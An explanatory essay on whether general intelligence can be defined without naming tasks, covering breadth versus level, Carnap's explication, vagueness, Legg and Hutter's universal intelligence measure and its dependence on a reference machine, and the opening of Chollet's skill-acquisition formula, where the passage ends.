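# Defining general intelligence without reference to tasks, and the comparison with life

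## What would it mean to define general intelligence without naming tasks?

General intelligence is the ability to succeed across a broad range of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists apply the term to people, some biologists to other animals, and computer scientists to machines. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is general intelligence in a machine, often but not always at human level or above. The definition is hard to make precise because nobody has settled which problems belong in the range or how much each should count. Some researchers pick a set of tests and measure intelligence by the scores. Others look for a definition that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tests, but whether one exists is disputed. Biologists similarly have no agreed definition of "life", though they use the word every day.

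Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper for systems that rival or surpass the human brain, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Shane Legg, an AI researcher who didn't know of that paper, later suggested the same term to Ben Goertzel, who needed a book title. Burnell and colleagues date the suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers it as "2002 or so".

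### Breadth and level

A chess engine can beat every human at chess, while a person who plays chess badly may still be able to cook a meal, argue a point and learn a new card game in an evening. Most people would call the engine narrow and the person general. A task is a problem with a way of scoring success at it, such as winning a chess game. An environment is whatever an agent (a person, an animal or a program) acts on and receives observations and rewards from, so a task is one kind of environment. A general system succeeds at many kinds of task, while a narrow one succeeds at only one or a few.

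Breadth is how many kinds of problem a system can handle, and level is how well it handles them. The engine has a superb level and hardly any breadth. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, argue that people have long used the phrase "general intelligence" without separating the two. People readily recognise the savant, who is brilliant at a few things, but seldom picture the reverse, an assistant that can do a wide range of things, all of them simple. Goertzel also distinguishes "generality of intelligence" from "degree of intelligence", and he adds that no real system will ever be totally general, though some are more general than others.

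How general an agent looks can depend on how the test items are grouped into tasks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the example of two agents that each solve 15 of 24 items (0.625), divided into six tasks of four items. The first agent solves at least one item in every task, while the second scores zero on two tasks. The first looks more general, and the variance of its task scores is far lower (0.016 against 0.203). But if the same items are grouped into four subject areas, the first agent fails everything in one area. If they are grouped by difficulty, the second agent is reliable on easy items and does much worse on harder ones, while the first is inconsistent at every difficulty.

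Their remedy is to plot success against difficulty. Let ψ(h) be an agent's average success on problems of difficulty h. Capability, their word for level, is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, taken over all difficulties from zero upwards.

Generality is greatest when the curve is a single step, with success on everything up to some difficulty and failure on everything beyond it. The assistant that does only simple things can then be perfectly general without being very capable. This definition doesn't refer to subject areas, but it needs a measure of difficulty, which may come from the problem itself (such as its size or the memory it takes up) or from how many other agents solve it. It also needs a set of problems to plot, so it still depends on a choice of tasks.

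### Four senses of "task-independent"

Someone who asks for a task-independent definition may want any of four different things.

On the mildest reading, the definition only has to avoid listing tasks, such as chess or cooking. One example is the proposal by Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) treat this as the currently accepted definition.

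A far stronger demand is that the definition be stable, meaning that it ranks systems in the same order whichever tasks a tester samples and whatever weight each task gets in the overall score. Some invented scores show how hard this is to meet. Suppose the engine scores 1 at chess and 0 at cooking, arguing and learning a new game, while the person scores 0.2 at chess and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 at the rest. With equal weights, the person wins by 0.5 to 0.25. Now suppose the tester counts chess as three tasks (openings, endgames and fast play), with the same scores on each. With six equally weighted tasks, the engine wins by 0.5 to 0.4, even though splitting chess this way doesn't look like cheating.

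If one system does at least as well as another on every task, no weighting of the tasks can give it a lower average score. If each system beats the other on some tasks, some weightings will favour the first and others the second. This often happens with real systems. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues report that in a competition for programs that play many video games, different algorithms did best on different games. A definition that reduces performance to a weighted average can therefore rank two systems independently of the weights only when one is never worse than the other. For every other pair, anyone using the definition has to justify the weights.

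A definition may also be task-independent because it refers to a process rather than to performance. François Chollet's definition, for example, concerns how efficiently a system learns. Weinbaum and Veitas go further. They argue that fixing a goal already fixes a problem, and that general intelligence starts earlier, when an agent forms or identifies the problems it will go on to solve. They also reject the idea of a "universal goal" that would cover all the others, since any course of action that serves some goals will harm others. This second argument seems weaker, because a measure can score an agent on each goal separately and then combine the scores, without requiring the agent to pursue every goal at once. That doesn't undermine their main point, but they admit that the fewer assumptions one makes about goals, agents and environments, the harder it becomes to state the concept formally.

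Finally, a definition may refer to whatever inside a system causes its performance. Such a definition can distinguish between two programs that give the same answers, one by working them out and the other by looking them up in an enormous stored table. This difference also matters to ordinary judgements. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* distinguishes between how well an agent performs, the quality of the program that drives it, and how well that program would do on average over other possible inputs. The study's participants saw one example of each agent's behaviour, so they had to estimate this average from the algorithm. By contrast, Burnell and colleagues, who work from a list of ten mental faculties such as memory and reasoning, deliberately focus on what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so.

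A definition can pass in one of these senses and fail in another. "Whatever causes high scores on these twelve tests" defines intelligence by its cause but still lists tasks. "Learns new board games quickly" describes a process but still names the games. Goertzel's formal definition in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) has no list of tasks, but it measures success relative to prior distributions over goals and environments, which somebody has to set beforehand. Changing those distributions may change the ranking. Goertzel intended this, because he wanted a definition closer to the intelligence of people and practical machines, which are partly specialised to their surroundings.

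### What a definition can be asked to do

How much these failures matter depends on what the definition is for. One traditional purpose is to give necessary and sufficient conditions. For example, a triangle is defined as a polygon with three sides, so all and only three-sided polygons are triangles. Such definitions are common in geometry, but most everyday words don't have them, and there may be no such conditions for "intelligent" that anybody could discover.

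In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a different job, which he called explication. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him describing it as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". The new concept replaces the old one for some purpose. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, it makes no sense to ask whether the replacement is correct. One can ask only whether it serves the purpose better than its rivals, and several explications of the same word can coexist.

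Carnap judged an explication by four criteria, each a matter of degree. It should be similar enough to the everyday concept to replace it in most uses. It should be exact, with clear rules for when it applies. It should be fruitful, by which he meant that it lets people state many general laws or theorems. And it should be as simple as the other three criteria allow, so simplicity serves mainly to break ties.

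Carnap's example was "fish". The everyday word once covered almost anything that lived in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called Piscis, that excludes sea mammals. The new concept fits the old usage less well, but zoologists accepted this because the narrower grouping served their research better.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies the same criteria to intelligence. Defining it as the time a person takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but would have nothing to do with what people mean by the word. Dictionary definitions stay close to ordinary usage but rely on words like "understand", which are about as unclear as "intelligence". Fruitfulness is perhaps the criterion that test designers most need to consider. Carnap noticed that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity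 by an exact description of tests, then dropped it when they found no laws connecting it with other quantities. By this standard, a precise score on a fixed set of tasks has not yet been shown to be a fruitful scientific concept.

A well-known objection to this method comes from the British philosopher Peter Strawson, who complained that to replace a concept is "to change the subject" and leaves the original problem unsolved. Someone who wants to know whether a machine is intelligent could make the same complaint if given a formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap replied that many such problems arise only because ordinary language is imprecise, and go away once someone states them exactly. He argued, for example, that "probability" had been used for two separate concepts, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event,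 and that writers who failed to say which they meant ran into trouble. "General intelligence" seems at least partly similar, since people easily confuse breadth with level. Strawson's complaint still has some force against an explication that drops most of what people cared about in the old word, but Carnap's own criterion of similarity also counts against such an explication.

Carnap also sorted concepts by their form. A classificatory concept puts things into classes ("warm"), a comparative one puts them in order ("warmer than"), and a quantitative one assigns numbers ("25 degrees"). For general intelligence, the three would be "is generally intelligent", "is more general than" and a score for generality. Chen notes that quantitative concepts are usually the most fruitful. But they need the most groundwork, and one can often do without them. For example, one can say that a person is more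 general than a chess engine without having a unit of generality or deciding how general a system must be to count as generally intelligent.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and degrees

When people disagree over whether a system is generally intelligent, the word may be unclear. One way a word can be unclear is vagueness of degree. "Tall", for example, depends only on height, but there is no fixed height at which someone becomes tall. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a man of 180 cm, where the question of whether he is tall has no absolute answer.

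"Religion" is unclear in another way, which the philosopher William Alston distinguished from the first and which is now often called combinatory vagueness. Several criteria bear on the word, such as belief in gods, ritual and a moral code. *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, a paper on types of vagueness, relates Alston's example, in which an activity that meets all the criteria is a religion and one that meets none is not. When an activity meets only some of them, the word's meaning doesn't settle which criteria, or how many, are enough. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts "intelligent" in this group because the word leaves open which qualities matter and how to combine them.

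Ambiguity is different from vagueness. "Bat" is ambiguous because it has two unrelated meanings, an animal and a piece of sports equipment, and a speaker can clear up the ambiguity by saying which one she meant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out, she can't do that with a vague word like "child", because saying that she means anyone under eighteen gives the word a new, sharper sense for her own purposes.

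All three can occur in one argument about a machine. If one side means breadth and the other means level, they disagree partly because they are using the term differently, and they can clear that part up once they notice. If they agree on breadth but not on how much is enough, the vagueness is one of degree. If one side requires a generally intelligent system to be able to learn after its release and the other requires only wide competence, the vagueness is combinatory, and measuring breadth more precisely won't resolve it.

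The fact that intelligence comes in degrees does not imply that there are borderline cases of intelligence. A borderline case is one to which a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when the facts are known. Height comes in degrees, but "taller than 173 cm" has no borderline cases, because a person is either over that line or not, however hard the measurement may be in practice. A word can also have borderline cases without a scale of degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cuts one head off a two-headed man. It is unclear whether this is decapitation because the word has no rule for a case that its users never had to deal with, not because the man falls near the middle of a scale.

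The same entry distinguishes cases that no inquiry could settle from cases that only look that way because the available tests are too weak. When a suspect had an identical twin, detectives sometimes couldn't tell which twin was the murderer, until they learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. They knew what "murderer" meant but lacked a way to tell the twins apart. Similarly, if few people have tested a machine, and only on a handful of tasks, better tests may settle whether it has general intelligence, so it would be premature to call it a borderline case.

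## Can intelligence be defined as average success across every possible environment?

One way to avoid choosing tasks is to count all of them. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. It adds up an agent's success across every environment that a computer could simulate, giving some environments more weight than others. The formula doesn't list any tasks, so it is task-independent in the mildest sense. However, its ranking of two agents can reverse when the weights change, and the weights depend on a choice that the formula leaves open.

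### The formula, step by step

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds each time with an action. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed each round and the agent guesses the number of heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

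The rewards show the agent the goal without using language, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog. A tester can therefore express almost any problem by deciding what earns a reward.

The next step is to score an agent in a single environment. If the score is the sum of the agent's rewards, it depends on when the counting stops. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Researchers often deal with this by discounting, which means shrinking later rewards at a fixed rate, but whoever picks the rate decides how patient an intelligent agent should be. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. They write V for the total reward an agent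 can expect in a given environment, so V lies between 0 and 1. This removes the need for one general rate, but each environment now sets its own timing through how quickly its rewards shrink.

The measure covers every environment whose behaviour a program can compute, including random ones if a program can compute their probabilities. A larger class would include environments with no finite description, but nobody could run those as tests, and most would have no pattern for an agent to learn.

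Since there are infinitely many computable environments, they can't all have the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those numbers for the first four values of k and gives 58 for the fifth. Test makers accept 10 and not 58 because the rule behind 10 is much simpler. If simple environments count for more, an agent that expects simple patterns will do better on average, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

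They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of coin tosses almost always has high complexity because the shortest way to produce it is usually to write it out. Program lengths depend on the computer that runs the programs, so one must first choose a reference machine, which has to be a universal computer (one that can run any program).

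Each additional bit of program length halves an environment's weight. An environment μ with complexity K(μ) therefore gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)). These are also the odds of hitting on its shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit. The universal intelligence of an agent π, which Legg and Hutter write as Υ (upsilon), is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

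The weights depend on how complex an environment is, which is different from how hard it is. An environment could behave in very complicated ways and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It would carry little weight because it is complex, but it would be easy for every agent.

Legg and Hutter check the formula against some simple agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it can only play chess, and chess is a single environment with a small weight. A very basic learning program does better. It records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, so it can learn simple patterns in many environments. But it would fail in an environment that rewards the agent only for switching between "up" and "down", because it doesn't take its own previous action into account. A version with a slightly longer memory would succeed there and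 should score higher overall. A version that also plans two steps ahead should do better still. For instance, it could climb a playground slide for no immediate reward, because sliding down brings more reward than resting at the bottom. So far, the measure agrees with the ordinary judgement that a chess engine is less general than a simple program that can learn in many environments.

### AIXI, and why nobody can compute the score

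Apart from a constant factor, the formula scores an agent by the reward it could expect in an environment drawn at random, with the weights as odds. The best possible agent would therefore start with the weights as its beliefs about which environment it is in and update them after each observation. It would then choose the action with the highest expected future reward across all the environments that remain possible. Hutter had already described this agent, which he called AIXI, and he and Legg derived their measure from the theory of AIXI, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that the measure is a good one.

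Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, is uncomputable. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to know what every shorter program produces. Some of those programs run forever, and there is no general method for telling which ones.

Legg and Hutter don't regard this as a flaw in their definition, which they compare with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity, and no finite set of tests can establish that. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct an obviously patterned sequence that passed them all. Similarly, Legg and Hutter think one should define intelligence as cleanly as possible and then look for better tests. This seems right about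 uncomputability, because an uncomputable definition can still be exact in Carnap's sense as long as it determines which agent scores higher, even if nobody can find out. The weights are a different problem, because the formula doesn't determine which agent scores higher until someone picks a machine.

The measure also doesn't depend on how an agent produces its behaviour. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an impossibly large table of stored answers. For a version of the measure that discounts later rewards, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a program can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's actions for enough of the early rounds and then repeating any fixed action. Someone who thinks intelligence depends on what causes good performance will find this unacceptable.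 François Chollet makes a related criticism of skill measures, that a high score may reflect what the builder put in more than anything the system can learn.

An agent's computing power doesn't affect its score either. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Learning speed does affect the score, though, because an agent that learns slowly collects less reward.

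### Turning the formula into a test

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a practical test from the formula. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction for producing random values. Each program served as an environment that received the agent's actions and returned a reward and an observation. Short programs are more likely to come up by chance than long ones, so random sampling gave simple environments more weight without the need to calculate their complexity. Legg and Veness discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps in any round. They ran each remaining program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

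They compared six agents, with 10,000 sampled programs for each except the slowest. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents came out in the following order, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks any action with equal probability |
| Freq | Favours the action with the best average reward and ignores observations |
| Q(0) | Learns the value of each action in each situation |
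| Q(λ) | A more general form of Q(0) that also passes credit back to earlier actions |
| HLQ(λ) | Like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model and simulating possible futures |

Legg and Veness had expected this order, and they got similar results after small changes to the machine, such as using 2, 10 or 20 symbols on its tape instead of 5. But the order did depend on the length of the trials. MC-AIXI learned slowly, so it ranked lower in shorter trials, while the order of the other agents stayed the same. In the original formula, the environments determined how much time an agent had to earn its rewards, but in this test the testers set that limit.

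The experiment shows that one can approximate the measure and get sensible results. It is weaker evidence that the choice of machine doesn't matter, since Legg and Veness tried only one machine and some variants of it. They call the dependence on the machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem. The agents were also fairly easy to rank, because several are refinements of others on the list, and one would expect the later ones to do better in most environments. Ranking two agents that are good at quite different things would be harder.

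It is also unclear whether such tests agree with ordinary judgements of people. Legg and Hutter don't know how a human would score, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. Legg and Veness mention a related test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did no better than a simple table-based version of Q-learning, the method behind three of the agents above. That test used small environments with random connections between their states. Legg and Veness suspect that these environments suited algorithms unusually well, and the test differed from their own. Still, if people also scored about as high as a simple learning program on the universal measure, that would count against it by Carnap's criterion of similarity, and most people would conclude that it didn't measure what they meant by general intelligence.

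### A change of machine can reverse a ranking

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, whose shortest programs on some reference machine are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Their weights are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Agent P is excellent in A and poor in B and C, while agent Q is the opposite. On a second machine, the program lengths are reversed, so A has a weight of 0.125 and C has a weight of 0.5.

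| Agent | Score in A | Score in B | Score in C | Total on first machine | Total on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.2625 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4875 | 0.7125 |

P is more intelligent on the first machine and Q on the second, although neither agent has changed. Programming languages naturally produce such differences. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling Lisp would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, whereas one resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. A developer who wanted a high score would work on whichever kind of environment the machine favoured.

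The invariance theorem might seem to prevent this. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first receives a translation program, so switching machines changes the Kolmogorov complexity of any object by no more than a fixed number of bits, however complex the object is. The change hardly matters for long strings, such as one with a complexity of a million bits on one machine and a million and ten on another.

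But the measure uses complexity as an exponent, and the shortest programs have the most weight. In the example, program lengths change by at most 2 bits, but a 2-bit change multiplies or divides a weight by four. One agent's total could fall to a quarter while the other's rose fourfold, so the theorem guarantees their ranking only if one agent's total is more than 16 times the other's. If lengths could change by 10 bits, the required ratio would be over a million. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that for any single environment, one can find a reference machine on which an agent's overall score almost equals its score in that environment.

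Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI, which by definition gets the highest possible score on the machine it is set up for, can score close to the lowest on another. They take the first action AIXI chooses when set up for an ordinary machine, and describe an environment in which that action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. A suitable machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. Measured on that machine, the same AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999.

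Changing the weights can also move almost any agent to the top. For any computable strategy, such as doing nothing, most of the weight can go to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that strategy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this kind of weighting a "dogmatic prior". With suitable weights of this kind, doing nothing scores as close to the maximum as one likes. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

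The choice of machine does much less harm in prediction. Someone who predicts a sequence sees the next value whether or not the guess was right, so the evidence gradually corrects a bad starting point. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the choice of machine is a problem only for short sequences, and putting a large body of existing knowledge in front of the sequence reduces the problem. But an agent finds out only about the actions it takes. If AIXI initially assigns a very high probability to disaster if it leaves a certain path, it will stay on the path and never learn otherwise, unless it expects almost no reward from staying. Evidence can't correct the weights in the intelligence measure at all, because they are part of the definition.

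Leike and Hutter use extreme machines, which they say should be considered unnatural. Their theorem shows that the formula ranks no agent above any other unless there is a reason to prefer some machines to others. It doesn't show that sensible machines would give very different results for real agents. But the example of P and Q suggests that the problem can also arise with less extreme machines, since a difference of two bits was enough.

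### Equal weights don't help

Weighting all environments equally is a way to avoid the favouritism of unequal weights. This is possible in a finite case, but then no agent does better on average than any other. This is the idea behind the no-free-lunch theorem, which Legg and Hutter credit to David Wolpert.

Suppose two predictors have to guess the next two values in a sequence of 0s and 1s. There are four possible continuations. The first predictor guesses 0 both times. The second guesses 0 first, then repeats whatever value has just appeared.

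| Continuation | Correct guesses by "always 0" | Correct guesses by "0, then repeat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other predictor would also average one correct guess, because the next value is 0 in half of the continuations and 1 in the other half. The same is true of the second guess, even after the predictor has seen the first value. It is also true whatever came earlier in the sequence. After a thousand zeros, predicting another zero does no better, across all four continuations, than predicting a one.

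Critics have argued that this theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply, correctly, that it doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight environments equally. But if equal weights can't separate a good learner from a bad one, the good learner's advantage must come from the unequal weights, that is, from the assumption that simple environments matter more. This assumption may well be reasonable, since scientists rely on something like it all the time and the world does seem to contain many simple patterns. But it is still an assumption about which environments count, and a task-independent definition was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

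### How many environments really count?

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that nearly all of the measure's infinitely many environments have a complexity above 100, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at 100 or below. The exact cut-off depends on the reference machine, but the weights always add up to a finite total, so some finite list of environments holds 99.9% of the weight. An agent that fails everywhere outside that list loses very little. In practice, therefore, the measure is close to a fixed set of tasks, and the reference machine determines which tasks are in it.

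Simple programs can still produce nontrivial environments. Legg and Veness looked through their sample and found that many programs of only around 30 symbols behaved in ways they couldn't understand. But almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and they found those with fewer than five uninteresting.

Alexander proposes that each environment vote for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. He argues that the margin means little because every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times as large. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when finitely many voters rank three or more options, any voting rule that meets some mild conditions makes one voter a dictator. With infinitely many voters, some rules meet those conditions without a dictator. Alexander builds his rule from an ultrafilter, which specifies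 for every possible group of environments whether that group is large enough to win. With the right kind of ultrafilter, no finite group can win, so a few simple environments can no longer decide the result.

However, this approach replaces the choice of weights with the choice of an ultrafilter, and different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Mathematicians have proved that ultrafilters of the right kind exist, but also that nobody can write down a specific one. Alexander accepts this and suggests that different choices may correspond to different types of intelligence. This fits with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubts about placing every system on a single scale.

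In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) builds the dependence into the definition. For him, calling a system an AGI makes sense only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution that gives each task a probability, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources such as computing time. Given these, the system must meet several conditions. The first, breadth, requires the system to reach a set score on a large enough share of the tasks. Others require, for example, that it can adapt within a task and that experience with some tasks helps it with new ones.

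His proof that generality is relative uses a system that does well on one task and badly on another. If the first task gets all the probability, the system passes a suitably chosen threshold, and if the second gets it all, the system fails. The proof is valid for a threshold on performance, but each of its distributions contains only one task, so nobody would choose them to test generality. It leaves open whether reasonable distributions, each with a wide variety of tasks, would lead to different conclusions about the systems that people want to compare.

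Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can make a system lose its status, but his proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate the breadth condition allows. Suppose the condition allows a system to fail on 5% of tasks, weighted by probability, and the system actually fails on 2%. If a tester moves 6% of the probability to a task the system can't do, its failure rate rises to about 8% and it no longer qualifies. If the tester moves only 1%, the rate rises to about 3% and the system still qualifies. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the system was already at the limit. Breadth in his sense is therefore more robust than he suggests, provided a system passes with room to spare.

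### Three replies

The most direct reply is to look for a natural reference machine, so that the choice is no longer arbitrary. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the machine's complexity, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* mentions choosing the universal machine with the fewest states. Such a rule would narrow the choice to one machine or a short list, and stop people from rigging the weights after seeing the results. But a machine with few states needn't give sensible weights to environments, so the rule is more a convention than a discovery about intelligence.

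Others have looked for a deeper reason to prefer some machines. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with a higher chance of moving to machines that are easy to imitate. A stable pattern in this process would have shown how natural each machine was, but Müller found that no such pattern exists. One could also require that an acceptable machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs. This would rule out some of the strangest cases, but somebody would then have to choose the standard machine.

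It may be possible to choose the problems so that the choice of machine matters less. José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, which Legg and Hutter discuss, consists of letter sequences such as "a, d, g, j", where the answer is "m". He included only sequences for which one answer has a much simpler explanation than any alternative, so a moderate change of machine shouldn't alter which answer is correct. He also replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that takes running time into account. People have taken the test, with plausible results. Legg and Hutter object that the C-test only measures prediction and never requires the test-taker to act or explore. As with prediction in general, the choice of machine matters less here only because the test covers a much narrower set of problems.

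Another reply is to take the weights from the real world. Legg and Veness consider a complex reference machine on which each challenge would be about as probable as it is in reality. A less ambitious version might include three-dimensional space and basic physics. They used a simple machine in their experiment because realistic ones are much harder to build. Goertzel's definition also allows this approach, because it leaves the weights open.

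With weights of this kind, a high score would mean that an agent is likely to do well at things that actually come up. The weights would probably also bring the measure closer to ordinary usage, in which a person is more generally intelligent than a table-based learning program. But the measure would no longer cover every possible environment on neutral terms. A fisherman and an accountant face different problems, and a web server faces hardly any of theirs, so whoever sets the weights has to decide whose problems to count. Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid basing the measure on any particular species or culture.

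The last reply is to drop the weights and compare two agents only when one is at least as good everywhere. This works for a finite list of tasks, but Leike and Hutter proved that it fails for the class of all computable environments. If two agents behave differently at some point, there is a simple environment that leads them to that point, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that acts as the first one does and nothing to an agent that acts otherwise. In a similar environment, the second agent gets the maximum and the first gets nothing. So no agent is at least as good as another in every environment and better in some, even when one is AIXI and the other does nothing.

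Ranking agents by their worst result doesn't solve the problem either. Majumdar shows that for a finite set of tasks, an agent's lowest possible average under any weighting is its score on its worst task. By that standard, Q beats P 0.3 to 0.2. But across all computable environments, every agent's worst score is zero, because one of those environments gives no reward whatever the agent does.

Comparisons that hold under every weighting therefore need a restricted set of environments, and somebody has to choose that set. A weaker but perhaps more useful approach is to report the range of weights under which a ranking holds. P beats Q whenever environment A has more than about 54% of the total weight, and Q beats P whenever A has less. On the first machine, A has about 57%, so a small change in the weights would reverse P's lead. Someone who knows this only has to decide whether A deserves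 more than about 54% of the weight, which depends on what they want the agent to do, and doesn't have to agree with anyone else on the exact weights.

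## Can intelligence be defined by how a system learns and not by what it achieves?

Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent by the reward it collects, so an agent that looks up every action in a stored table can score as well as one that works out what to do. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead. A definition of this kind still leaves room for dispute over which skills count, because a system can be quick to learn some and slow to learn others.

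### How to buy skill

A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things, so it is reasonable to infer that a strong human player is intelligent. Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues that the same inference fails for machines, because a developer can give a program skill without giving it any ability to learn other things.

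One way to make a system do well on a test is to write the solution by hand. An engineer might study a type of IQ puzzle, work out how to solve it and turn the method into a program. The program will do well, but the engineer did the thinking. Chollet compares such a program to the paper on which someone has written a proof.

The other way is to supply more data. For example, a program could store every situation in its data with a good response to each, then handle a new situation by reusing the response to the most similar stored one. This program can generalise a little, and more data won't improve that ability. But if the developer can generate unlimited examples, as with a video game, the program will eventually have a close match for almost every situation and will play very well.

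Chollet's example of skill that came from data is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, though only in a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for people who weren't champions to find reliable ways to beat it. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 all worked rather like the lookup program, but he left open whether later ones might generalise better.

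Chollet's main point doesn't depend on how later systems turned out. If the developers knew the task in advance, a high score could come from good learning, hand-written rules or a huge amount of practice, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. He adds that testing a system on many tasks doesn't help as long as the developers know all of them. This seems slightly too strong. Reaching high scores on a thousand different tasks through hand-written rules or practice takes much more work than doing so on one, so success at all of them is better evidence of general ability, though not conclusive.

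### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. In his framework, a system first practises a task and gets feedback. It then produces a "skill program", a frozen version of what it has learned, which has to handle new situations on its own. Chollet attributes skill to this program and intelligence to the system that produced it.

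With slightly simplified symbols, the formula is:

I = average over all tasks in the scope of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (B + E) ]

The scope is the set of tasks that count. For each task, θ is the skill level the tester requires, and ω is the value the tester places on reaching it. C is a course of training that gets the system to the required skill, and p(C) is the probability of that course. A system that succeeds after half of its possible courses of training therefore gets roughly half the credit.

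The other three terms use Kolmogorov complexity. Built-in knowledge, B, is the fraction of the solution that the system already contains when training starts, where the solution is the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the test. If that program is 1,000 bits long and someone with a copy of the untrained system would need only 200 more bits to write it, B is 0.8. Knowledge unrelated to the task hardly affects B.

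Experience, E, is the relevant information in training that is new to the system at each step. Suppose two systems go through the same 100 training steps, and one absorbs everything it needs in the first ten while the other takes all 100. Chollet counts only ten steps of experience for the fast learner, because the other 90 contain nothing new to it. The slow learner needs to see the same information several times, and Chollet counts it each time.

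Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the fraction of the solution still missing once you have both the untrained system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. In one of Chollet's examples, a system that labels numbers as true or false learns in training that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The rule "true if above zero" is short and fits both examples, but it fails the test, where −0.1 should be labelled true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets this right, since −0.1 is 0.25 away from 0.15 and 0.65 away from −0.75. Chollet's explanation is that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that looked useless in the past.

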